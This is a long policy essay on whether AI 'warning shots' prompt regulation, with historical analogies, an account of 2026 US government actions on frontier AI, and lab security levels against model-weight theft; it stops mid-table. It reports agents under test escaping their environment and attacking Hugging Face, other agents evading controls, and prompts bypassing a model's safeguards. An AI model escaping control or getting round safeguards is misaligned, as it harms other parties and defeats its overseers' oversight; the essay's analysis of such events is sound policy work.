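Writers on AI safety use "warning shot" for a harmful event that alarms people in time to prevent something worse. Some define it by its effect. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, asked which events would change the minds of more than half of those who dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe that humanity could not recover from. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces such risks by increasing concern. Under either definition, an event that changed nobody's mind isn't a warning shot, so asking whether warning shots work makes little sense.

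A definition that allows the question has to describe the event and leave out the reaction. On this definition, a warning shot has four features:

1. It does serious harm.
2. The public and officials learn of it soon after it happens.
3. Most of them believe that AI played a major part.
4. Society recovers, with its government and economy still working.

A costly cyberattack with disputed attribution has every feature except a shared belief about AI's role. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota. According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, nobody had yet confirmed whether the attackers used AI. If investigators took a year to establish AI's role in a much worse attack, most of the political attention would be gone by then.

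A near miss known only to a laboratory lacks both harm and visibility, although it may change how the laboratory works. It could still cause alarm if an employee leaked it. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht argues that even public near misses rarely matter politically because few make national headlines. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is harder to classify, since it was public and clearly attributed but killed nobody. At the other extreme, a pandemic could do so much damage that governments would have no capacity left for AI policy.

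For decades, political scientists have studied similar events, which Thomas Birkland called focusing events. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), which draws on his work, describes them as rare, highly visible shocks that concentrate harm and hold people's attention. Birkland's definition also covers events that only reveal a possible future harm, so a well-publicised near miss could be a focusing event without being a warning shot.

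John Kingdon's idea of a policy window explains why some shocks lead to laws and others don't. The Option Space's *When have warning shots led to international* summarises his three conditions: a problem that people can't deny, a workable solution that experts have already developed, and favourable politics. Major change becomes possible for a short time when all three coincide and someone is ready to push a solution through. A warning shot can make the problem undeniable and may shift the politics, but it can't supply a worked-out solution.

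### Three predictions

People who expect a disaster to bring sound regulation assume that it would end the argument about whether AI is dangerous, that good proposals would exist by then, and that officials would adopt them before attention moved on. Few writers predict this outright. Chatham House thinks a major disruption will probably be necessary to end the deadlock over global AI governance. It cites the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion, after which states agreed to binding conventions on nuclear safety that the Cold War had blocked. But it also warns that crises are more likely to produce some kind of governance than good governance. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues more modestly that governments are bad at acting on forecasts, so pauses and mandatory oversight may be open to discussion only after a failure has happened.

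The prediction that a disaster would lead to hasty, lasting controls assumes that the public would blame a company or a type of model, that politicians would compete to punish it, and that nobody influential would later want to undo the result. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer lc (2022) makes the case for this prediction in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, arguing that people could blame an AI disaster on an industry and some well-known companies, whereas a pandemic seems natural and leaves nobody to blame. If the media could attribute millions of deaths to an AI laboratory, lc expects a near shutdown of AI research and a long-term response like the one to September 11, including some badly aimed measures.

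One commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* observed that restrictions are easier to pass than preparations, because voters notice public spending but not lost growth. Another pointed out that nuclear regulation barely touched weapons programmes, and suggested that the AI equivalent would be a ban on the public buying powerful chips while the laboratories carried on. That would be almost pure centralization, and its supporters could sincerely call it a safety measure.

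The prediction that little would change has the most defenders. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher also work, defends it in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022). He points out that COVID-19 killed tens of millions of people, yet the world did not ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, even though only a few researchers had a stake in it. He expects a worse response to an AI disaster because AI has enormous commercial interests behind it.

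Commenters on *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* replied that governments have acted sensibly on other threats, such as the Y2K computer bug, asteroids and poorly guarded Soviet weapons. Soares's example is also weaker now than in 2022. In May 2025 Donald Trump ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and suspended it at home until officials wrote new rules. These restrictions came five years after the outbreak, when an administration that blamed the pandemic on a laboratory leak took office.

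Leicht gives a different reason to expect little AI regulation. After a cyberattack, people would deal with the blackouts and extortion first and ask how the hackers did it much later. Governments would tighten security at power companies and hospitals rather than regulate models. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* adds that AI would help develop vaccines and defend networks, so a disaster could become an argument for using more AI.

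*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with game theory. It models two developers racing to build human-level AI, where the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts both. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster would do each developer 100 units of harm, and that either one's system would have a 10% chance of causing one. Each developer's expected harm is then 10 units, whoever wins. If a warning shot persuades both that a disaster would do 200 units of harm, the expected harm rises to 20 but is still the same whoever wins, so neither has any new reason to slow down.

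The result is worse if each developer thinks its own system is safer. If each puts the risk of disaster at 10% from its own system and 20% from its rival's, letting the rival win adds an expected loss of 10 when a disaster does 100 units of harm, and 20 when it does 200. A warning shot that raises the expected harm therefore makes each developer hurry. The paper acknowledges that a warning shot severe enough to make regulators impose liability would change the race. The model therefore explains why companies wouldn't restrain themselves, but not what governments would do.

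A government might also respond by racing to develop AI faster. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States spent far more on rockets and science. If an AI disaster had the same effect, a government might take over the leading laboratories. Soares and Leicht could then be right that the disaster would bring no useful safety rules, but control over AI would still become much more concentrated.

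### What forecasters expect

There is little forecasting on this question, and most of it measures something slightly different. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* reports a study of people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.10%. They said a series of warning shots that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate only to 0.25%, while tests showing that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down would raise it to 1%.

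These figures show how hard it is to convince sceptics that AI could end humanity, but governments can regulate AI without believing it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.25% may still want to ban a model that criminals used to shut down hospitals.

One commenter on Soares's essay had set up a prediction market on whether a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. It stood at 7%. In another forum discussion, a writer considered a catastrophe that killed a million people in or near the rich world and that everyone blamed on AI. The writer put the chance above 75% that nearly all seriously dangerous AI work would then stop for at least a month, and thought a stop of at least a year more likely than not. The two forecasts are compatible because the second assumes a far larger disaster with no dispute about its cause.

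### Thalidomide, Three Mile Island and Bhopal

Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea. After it went on sale in West Germany in 1957, more than 10,000 babies around the world were born with severe defects, often with shortened limbs. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of its safety. About 17 American babies were affected, mostly through samples the manufacturer had given to doctors.

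Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over prices, and his bill was in trouble. Newspaper reports of Kelsey's story in July 1962 revived it, and Congress passed it unanimously that October, without most of its provisions on prices. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe before the FDA would approve it. The effectiveness requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. The disaster led Congress to pass a proposal that its supporters had written for other reasons.

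The rules have lasted for more than sixty years, and regulators in many countries have adopted similar ones. People still disagree about whether they were an overreaction. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that they had more than halved the number of new drugs without making the remaining ones noticeably better. His critics answered that the decline had begun before 1962.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. No one is known to have died from the radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing licences for a time, then required better training, better emergency plans and redesigned control rooms. It also placed resident inspectors at every plant, extending a programme it had started shortly before the accident.

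lc's main evidence that a disaster can cripple an industry is Three Mile Island, which lc says led to rules that made new nuclear plants uneconomic. The rules did add cost and delay, but utilities had already cancelled dozens of reactors by 1979 because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Many half-built plants still opened in the 1980s. The accident probably prolonged a decline that was already under way.

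In December 1984, about 40 tonnes of toxic gas leaked overnight from Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people within days. India passed a broad environmental law in 1986 and tightened its factory rules in 1987, though enforcement remained weak. Parliament had also given the government the sole right to represent the victims in court. This was supposed to help people who couldn't afford to sue an American company, but it also let the government decide for them whether to settle. In 1989 the government settled their claims for $470 million, which many victims considered far too little.

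The Bhopal deaths were in India, but Congress acted too after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to hospital in August 1985. A 1986 law made companies tell local officials and the public which dangerous chemicals they stored and released. Unions and environmental groups had already won similar laws in several states. Congress did not require most high-risk plants to have accident-prevention plans until 1990.

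| Disaster and country that responded | Harm in that country | Proposal available beforehand | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, United States | About 17 affected babies | Kefauver's drug bill | Proof that drugs work before sale |
| Three Mile Island, United States | No confirmed deaths | Resident inspectors, but few of the other reforms | Stricter and costlier regulation |
| Bhopal, United States | None from the leak itself | State right-to-know laws | Public disclosure, with prevention rules later |
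| Bhopal, India | Thousands of deaths | Little | New laws, weakly enforced |
| COVID-19 and laboratory research, United States | Over a million deaths | Contested proposals | Funding restrictions after five years |

### What separated the outcomes

Having proposals ready made action quicker but did not ensure that the action fitted the disaster. AI proposals already in circulation include incident reporting, liability, licences for large training runs and restrictions on open-weight models. Their supporters would press for all of them after a disaster, whatever its cause. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* openly recommends amplifying the incidents that best support one's preferred policy. This is normal politics, but it means that the first proposal adopted may be the one with the best-organised supporters.

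Experienced agencies also helped. The FDA and the nuclear regulator had staff who understood their industries and could write detailed rules, whereas India had too few inspectors to enforce its laws. No AI regulator has comparable experience, so a government in a hurry would probably turn to its security agencies.

People agreed on which drug, reactor or factory had caused the harm, even though Union Carbide blamed the Bhopal leak on sabotage. They still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. The cause of an AI disaster would probably be disputed too, particularly if the attackers had used several models.

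Organised interest groups kept the issue on the policy agenda after news coverage faded. Birkland found that earthquakes led to more sustained policy work than hurricanes did, largely because earthquake scientists and engineers formed a community that used each disaster to press for reform. Many such groups work on AI, but they disagree with one another. The AI industry is also divided in a way the nuclear industry was not, since developers of closed models could gain customers from a ban on open models.

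### Whether size matters

In the American cases, Congress and regulators did more after a few injuries than they did about laboratory research after a million deaths. Size still matters at the extremes, because an event that hurt nobody would probably get little attention, and one that killed millions could justify powers that no legislature would otherwise consider. Between those extremes, the cause and the politics seem to matter more than the number of people harmed.

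The order of events may also matter. Leicht expects the first AI shock to have the greatest political effect, because parties take positions and write laws then, and opinions have hardened by the time later shocks occur. He compares this to France in the 1930s, which reacted to German rearmament by working harder on the Maginot Line, border fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. If the first prominent AI disaster were a stock-market panic over a faked video, governments might write rules about fakes that would be useless against a pathogen.

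### Whether plans prevent overreaction

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the US government have formal plans for specific AI emergencies, with triggers for activating them, regular drills and a clear division of duties between agencies. In one of its three scenarios, which is close to the start of the first path, users get around the safeguards of a publicly released model to develop biological weapons. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies decide in advance what counts as an incident and report any that occur to an agency, which would contain the damage and then work to prevent a repeat.

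*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that advance planning could reduce overreaction because people make better rules before they know who will gain from them, and suggests that early commitments can counteract panic. Planning early also gives people time to notice a rule's side effects. For example, commenters on *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning* debated a rule that limits the release of new models but lets companies keep training them. One thought it would cut investment and slow the industry. Another agreed about investment but objected that outsiders would no longer see what the companies were building.

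The danger is that a plan makes sweeping powers easier to use. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that human rights suffer more where emergencies are easier to declare, which suggests that this worry is realistic. The most ambitious plan, Barnett and Scher's Off Switch, calls for states to build the technical and legal means to halt AI development before there is agreement that a halt is necessary. The system is meant to be international, but a government that controlled it alone could stop its competitors and continue its own work.

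Plans for finding out what happened carry much less of this risk than plans that grant new authority. LawAI, a legal research institute, has called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident. Reporting and investigation would mostly help officials identify which model caused the incident. Response capabilities could mean anything from a hotline to the power to shut down data centres, so their risk would depend heavily on the details.

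A plan for emergency authority would be safer if it set out the limits on the powers as precisely as the powers themselves. It could state which models the powers cover, what evidence officials need to use them, when they expire and who has to vote to extend them. Drills could also test those limits, with officials practising how to establish whether a model was to blame and how to hand the powers back afterwards.

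## How governments responded to the AI alarms of 2026

In June 2026 the US government took emergency action over AI without any published limits on its powers. The Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched both off worldwide. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the government responded over the following months with voluntary pledges and new task forces. Neither event was a misuse catastrophe, so they provide evidence only about the middle of the first path, which covers how officials respond when AI alarms them and what powers they keep afterwards.

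### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

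Three days later Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

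The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including several of its own older models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

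Officials gave reporters several different reasons for the order. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) describes one account in which the National Security Agency had verified the bypass, and another in which officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to a model. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the warning. These reasons call for different measures. Keeping foreigners out makes some sense if a Chinese group was using the model, but little sense if the concern was a bypass that an American criminal could use just as easily.

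### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department often sends such letters to companies selling chip technology to China and doesn't publish them. An order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

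Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The other was a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. As the Harvard Law Review pointed out, Lutnick applied this country-specific rule to all foreign nationals, so a Canadian programmer needed the same permission as a Russian one.

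The department also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software was not an export, because the customer never receives the software. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that authority. An analysis in Lawfare noted that export controls fit a model's weights best, but Anthropic's weights never left its servers. A control on the weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

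The president did not have to declare an emergency for any of this, so the limits in the National Emergencies Act did not apply. But the order bypassed ordinary procedure. On June 18 four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the Commerce Department had followed the notice process in the 2018 law and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability (Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls, 2026).

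Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The withdrawal may have left the court with nothing to decide, in which case the department's new interpretation of the law would remain in place without a ruling on it.

### The terms of the withdrawal

Lutnick first relaxed the order for Mythos 5 on June 26, letting a list of trusted partners use the model while reserving the right to change the terms. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American organisations and government agencies. On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

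The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick as saying that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the two models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. In a more detailed account, Anthropic said it would give government evaluators early access to major new models and their safeguards, tell officials about serious safeguard bypasses, and set aside staff and computing capacity for joint research. The company said it had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so the June order accounts for only part of this cooperation.

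Anthropic also trained a new filter that, by its account, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter wrongly flags more harmless coding requests than before. This burdens users, and the filter added little safety if weaker models could do the same thing.

The department kept the option of reimposing the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that Lutnick set out no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. According to Slaughter and May, restrictions on Mythos 5 for organisations outside the United States remained after the department withdrew the requirement. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to international partners.

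Anthropic said in its Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It complained that the directive met none of those conditions.

### Executive Order 14409 and the request to OpenAI

On June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed a gentler policy, Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and a voluntary framework for reviewing them. Developers who took part could give the government access for 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but the administration pulled it in May over concerns that it would hold back American companies. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or approval.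 *The Fable Fiasco*, published by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, called the action against Anthropic "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed".

The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, more than two months after the deadline. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) described it as a de facto licensing system and listed basic unanswered questions, including which models it covers. Because the test is classified, developers may not know how close a model is to the threshold.

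Until the administration publishes the framework's text, outsiders can't check the claim that it exempts Chinese open-weight models. A formal exemption might make little practical difference, because the review is voluntary and a Chinese company that intends to publish its weights has little reason to submit its model and wait for Washington. In practice, the government would review American closed models while comparable Chinese ones circulated freely.

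OpenAI's experience shows how voluntary cooperation worked in practice. In late June the government asked it to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, and the company released it first to a small group of vetted partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected to release the model more widely within weeks. Chief executive Sam Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The government seems to have cited no legal power for the request, and it had little need to only two weeks after the letter to Anthropic.

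### The breach of Hugging Face and what followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face without instructions from a human attacker. OpenAI and other companies later disclosed more cases of agents escaping their controls, often after weeks or months and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA, a Singaporean news channel. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of OpenAI, and legislators proposed new laws. The law firm Slaughter and May listed the AI Kill Switch Act, which it described as still a proposal, among more than 1,800 AI bills introduced in 46 state legislatures by July.

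The White House's main response came on September 29, when Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on what he now calls "super intelligence". The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities through internal controls and dedicated teams, work with independent auditors, and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. At the signing, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

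On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The force adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the force had also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. The report will cover threats to computer networks and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of AI models. The force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

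The force's most concrete job is to build a system through which companies report security breaches, bypasses of safeguards and similar incidents. This could correct the worst failure of the summer, which was that the government and the public often learned late about escaped agents. In November the force also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about such threats was due to expire in December.

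The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend priorities and write guidance for prosecutors. The task force uses powers the department already had. It also absorbed a task force that the department created in January to challenge state AI laws, along with that group's pending matters.

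The companies met officials on December 3 and set dates for carrying out the accord. They agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also said they would "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by January 31.

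### A second use of export controls

In November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to AI chips. American law already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. The new rule requires licences for chips going to large data centres that serve these companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

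The rule wasn't a response to the summer's alarms. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) links its timing to a scandal involving Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company that is under criminal investigation and says its business is lawful. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the department had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside export controls. The department had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to change the law. It claimed authority over remote access twice in five months, having earlier disclaimed it.

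The department followed a better procedure the second time. It published the rule, which took effect on November 19, and gave the public 60 days to comment. It also formally withdrew a broader Biden-era export rule that it had already stopped enforcing.

| Measure | Power and legal basis | End date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to Anthropic | Licences for foreign access, under the 2018 export-control law | None | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days and may reimpose it |
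| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary review of new models, under the president's authority over agencies | None reported | In force, with the review framework still unpublished in mid-October |
| Request over GPT-5.6 | Informal, with no legal power cited | None set, though OpenAI called it short-term | No formal rule, but a precedent for staged release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None unless legislators pass it | Not applicable | A proposal when Slaughter and May described it |
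| September accord | Voluntary pledges by six companies | None reported | First deadline on December 31 |
| Super Intelligence Force | Advice and coordination, reporting to the president | 120-day period ends in February 2027 | At work on incident reporting |
| Justice Department task force | Coordination of existing powers, by internal memorandum | None reported | At work |
| Rule on remote access to chips | Licences for chips and data centres, under the 2018 law | None reported | In force, with public comments open until January |

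### Why the controls fell on closed developers

The first path begins when people misuse open models, but none of the alarms that drove these measures started that way. The June order followed a reported bypass of a closed model's safeguards, and the pressure after July came mainly from agents that closed developers were testing. So it isn't surprising that the government acted against closed developers.

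Closed American models were easier for the US government to restrict than open Chinese ones. Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 for every customer in an evening, whereas an order to withdraw Kimi K2.7 would have left every downloaded copy working. Export regulations also exclude software that its makers have distributed widely, according to the Harvard Law Review. Anthropic could plausibly have tried to use this exception for Fable 5, but it seems a much better fit for a model that anyone can download. And a Chinese developer has far less to fear from an American official's letter than a company in San Francisco does.

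Politics may also have played a part. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was still fighting that label in court when the June order arrived. Nobody has shown that the order was a punishment, and the GPT-5.6 request shows that officials were also worried about other companies' models. But without published criteria for using this power, it is hard to tell whether an order is a punishment or a response to concerns about a model.

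For the first path, this means a government can extend its control over AI without any open-model disaster. If a disaster did happen, officials might again tighten control over the companies they can regulate, even if the attackers had used a model outside their control. The order also gave foreign customers a reason to avoid depending on American closed models. Slaughter and May's interview with two lawyers from the American firm Cravath advises companies that rely on a single American provider to prepare alternatives. An open-weight model could be one, since Washington can't switch off a model that runs on a company's own machines.

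### Ratchet, underreaction or ordinary lawmaking

On a strict reading, 2026 gives little support to the ratchet thesis, since the government imposed one drastic control and removed it within three weeks. The case for a ratchet rests on what the department kept, which was its right to reimpose the order and its new interpretation of export law. These powers can influence companies even when no order is in force, if companies expect the government to use them again. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that didn't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

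The government was already testing new models before the order, and the administration had drafted a pre-release review before Amazon found its bypass, so these measures might have gone ahead anyway. The June episode went further by showing that officials would shut down a model already on sale. But it lasted eighteen days and involved one company, which is too little evidence to show that officials will do this regularly.

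The Cato Institute argues that any president can now remove a model from the market without published reasons, clear criteria or an appeal. Cato is largely right about the executive's discretion, but it goes too far in claiming that a company cannot go to court. Legion LegalTech sued within weeks, and Anthropic could presumably have done the same. The larger obstacle is that a company losing revenue every day has a strong incentive to settle before a judge can rule.

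People who think the government did too little can point to its response to the Hugging Face breach. After AI agents attacked another company's systems, the main result was a set of promises with no legal penalties. The companies choose their own auditors, and the first deadlines fall more than five months after the attack. Oddly, the bypass of Fable 5 was the milder alarm but drew the harsher response. One defence is that OpenAI could fix its own test environment, while officials feared that anyone might exploit the bypass. Still, the breach did damage, and Anthropic says it knew of no harm from the bypass.

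Michael's threat makes the accord somewhat less voluntary than it looks, but he threatened companies that fail to cooperate with the government, not companies that fail safety audits. Officials could therefore tolerate careless tests at a cooperative company and revoke the licence of a company with excellent tests after a political quarrel. A government can thus react too weakly to the danger and still gain too much discretion over the industry, as seems to have happened in the United States in 2026.

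Ordinary lawmaking continued, mostly in the states. Colorado, California, New York and Texas have enacted AI laws, but there is still no comprehensive federal one. Members of Congress questioned the June order, a customer challenged it in court, and the November rule went out for public comment. But the most important federal measures came from the executive branch, and the Justice Department's new task force took over the job of challenging the states' laws. The Super Intelligence Force could move the federal response closer to ordinary lawmaking if it ends its 120 days by asking Congress for a statute with published criteria and a right of appeal. It could also leave the June powers as they are, which would not require a vote.

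## Whether a concentrated AI project is more likely to be robbed

The second path assumes that concentrating the most capable AI attracts thieves, leakers and copiers, and that some of them succeed. The leading American laboratories probably can't yet keep out a determined foreign government, so a serious attempt at theft would have a good chance of succeeding. It is much less clear that concentration makes theft more likely. A single project would be a more valuable target than any of today's companies, but it could also pay for better defences, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

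### What a thief could take

A thief could take a model's weights, the methods its developer used to train it, or access to the running model. The weights are the most valuable because they hold the result of everything that went into training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Whoever steals the weights pays only to run the model, which at the time cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that a thief could remove the safeguards and redistribute the model on a large scale.

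The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which makes theft easier to prevent. A developer can watch for large transfers and limit them, and most people who work with a model never need to copy its weights.

Training methods are harder to guard. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that these methods exist in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads, so an employee can give one away in a casual conversation or a conference talk. They think stolen methods could save a rival years of work. But the rival would still need chips, data and time to train a model. A government or a large company might manage that, but a criminal gang almost certainly couldn't.

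Someone who steals a customer's or employee's account can use a closed model only until the developer shuts the account, so the capability doesn't spread permanently unless the thief trains another model on the closed model's answers.

### RAND's five security levels

The RAND report ranks defences by the attackers they would probably stop. Nevo and colleagues based the ranking on published evidence and on interviews with 32 experts, including government security officials and senior staff at AI companies.

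| Level | Attackers the defences would probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack everyone at once |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or take whatever opportunity they find |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies, of the kind they can mount more than 100 times a year |
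| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The experts agreed fairly well about what criminals could do but much less about what the strongest states could do, so levels 4 and 5 are the least certain. Level 2 isn't designed to stop a company's own employees, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that stage.

According to RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), a company could reach level 3 within six to 12 months by putting 262 security controls in place. Level 5 is far harder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years to spend it. The draft standard would disconnect the computers that hold the weights from all outside networks and put staff through the strictest vetting a private company can manage, though Thiergart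 and colleagues are unsure whether that vetting would be enough without the government's help. Some of the buildings and hardware take years to produce, so their task force aims only to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

### Where the leading laboratories stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters said it could not verify the report, in a story carried by the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah.

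On-the-record assessments were similar. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at level 3, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods, and said it didn't believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. In an undated talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4.

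None of these estimates is a published audit. If they are roughly right, criminal gangs would find the laboratories hard but not impossible to rob, and the best state hackers would probably succeed if they made the theft a priority. The premise that some attempts succeed is therefore much better supported for governments than for anyone else.

The laboratories have a strong commercial reason not to improve their security faster. Rosen says that isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access could slow model development. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to a Reuters investigation republished by NDTV. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. OpenAI replied that it invests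 heavily in security. One source said that in August an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work.

This is a point in favour of a single project, since it would have no American competitors. It would still have Chinese ones, though, and officials who merged the laboratories to beat China might be just as reluctant to slow down.

### What intruders have reached so far

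In the best-documented incidents at the leading laboratories, intruders obtained information about models or reached internal systems, but no one is known to have taken the weights.

| Company and date | Intruder | What the intruder reached | What the company or prosecutors say |
|---|---|---|---|
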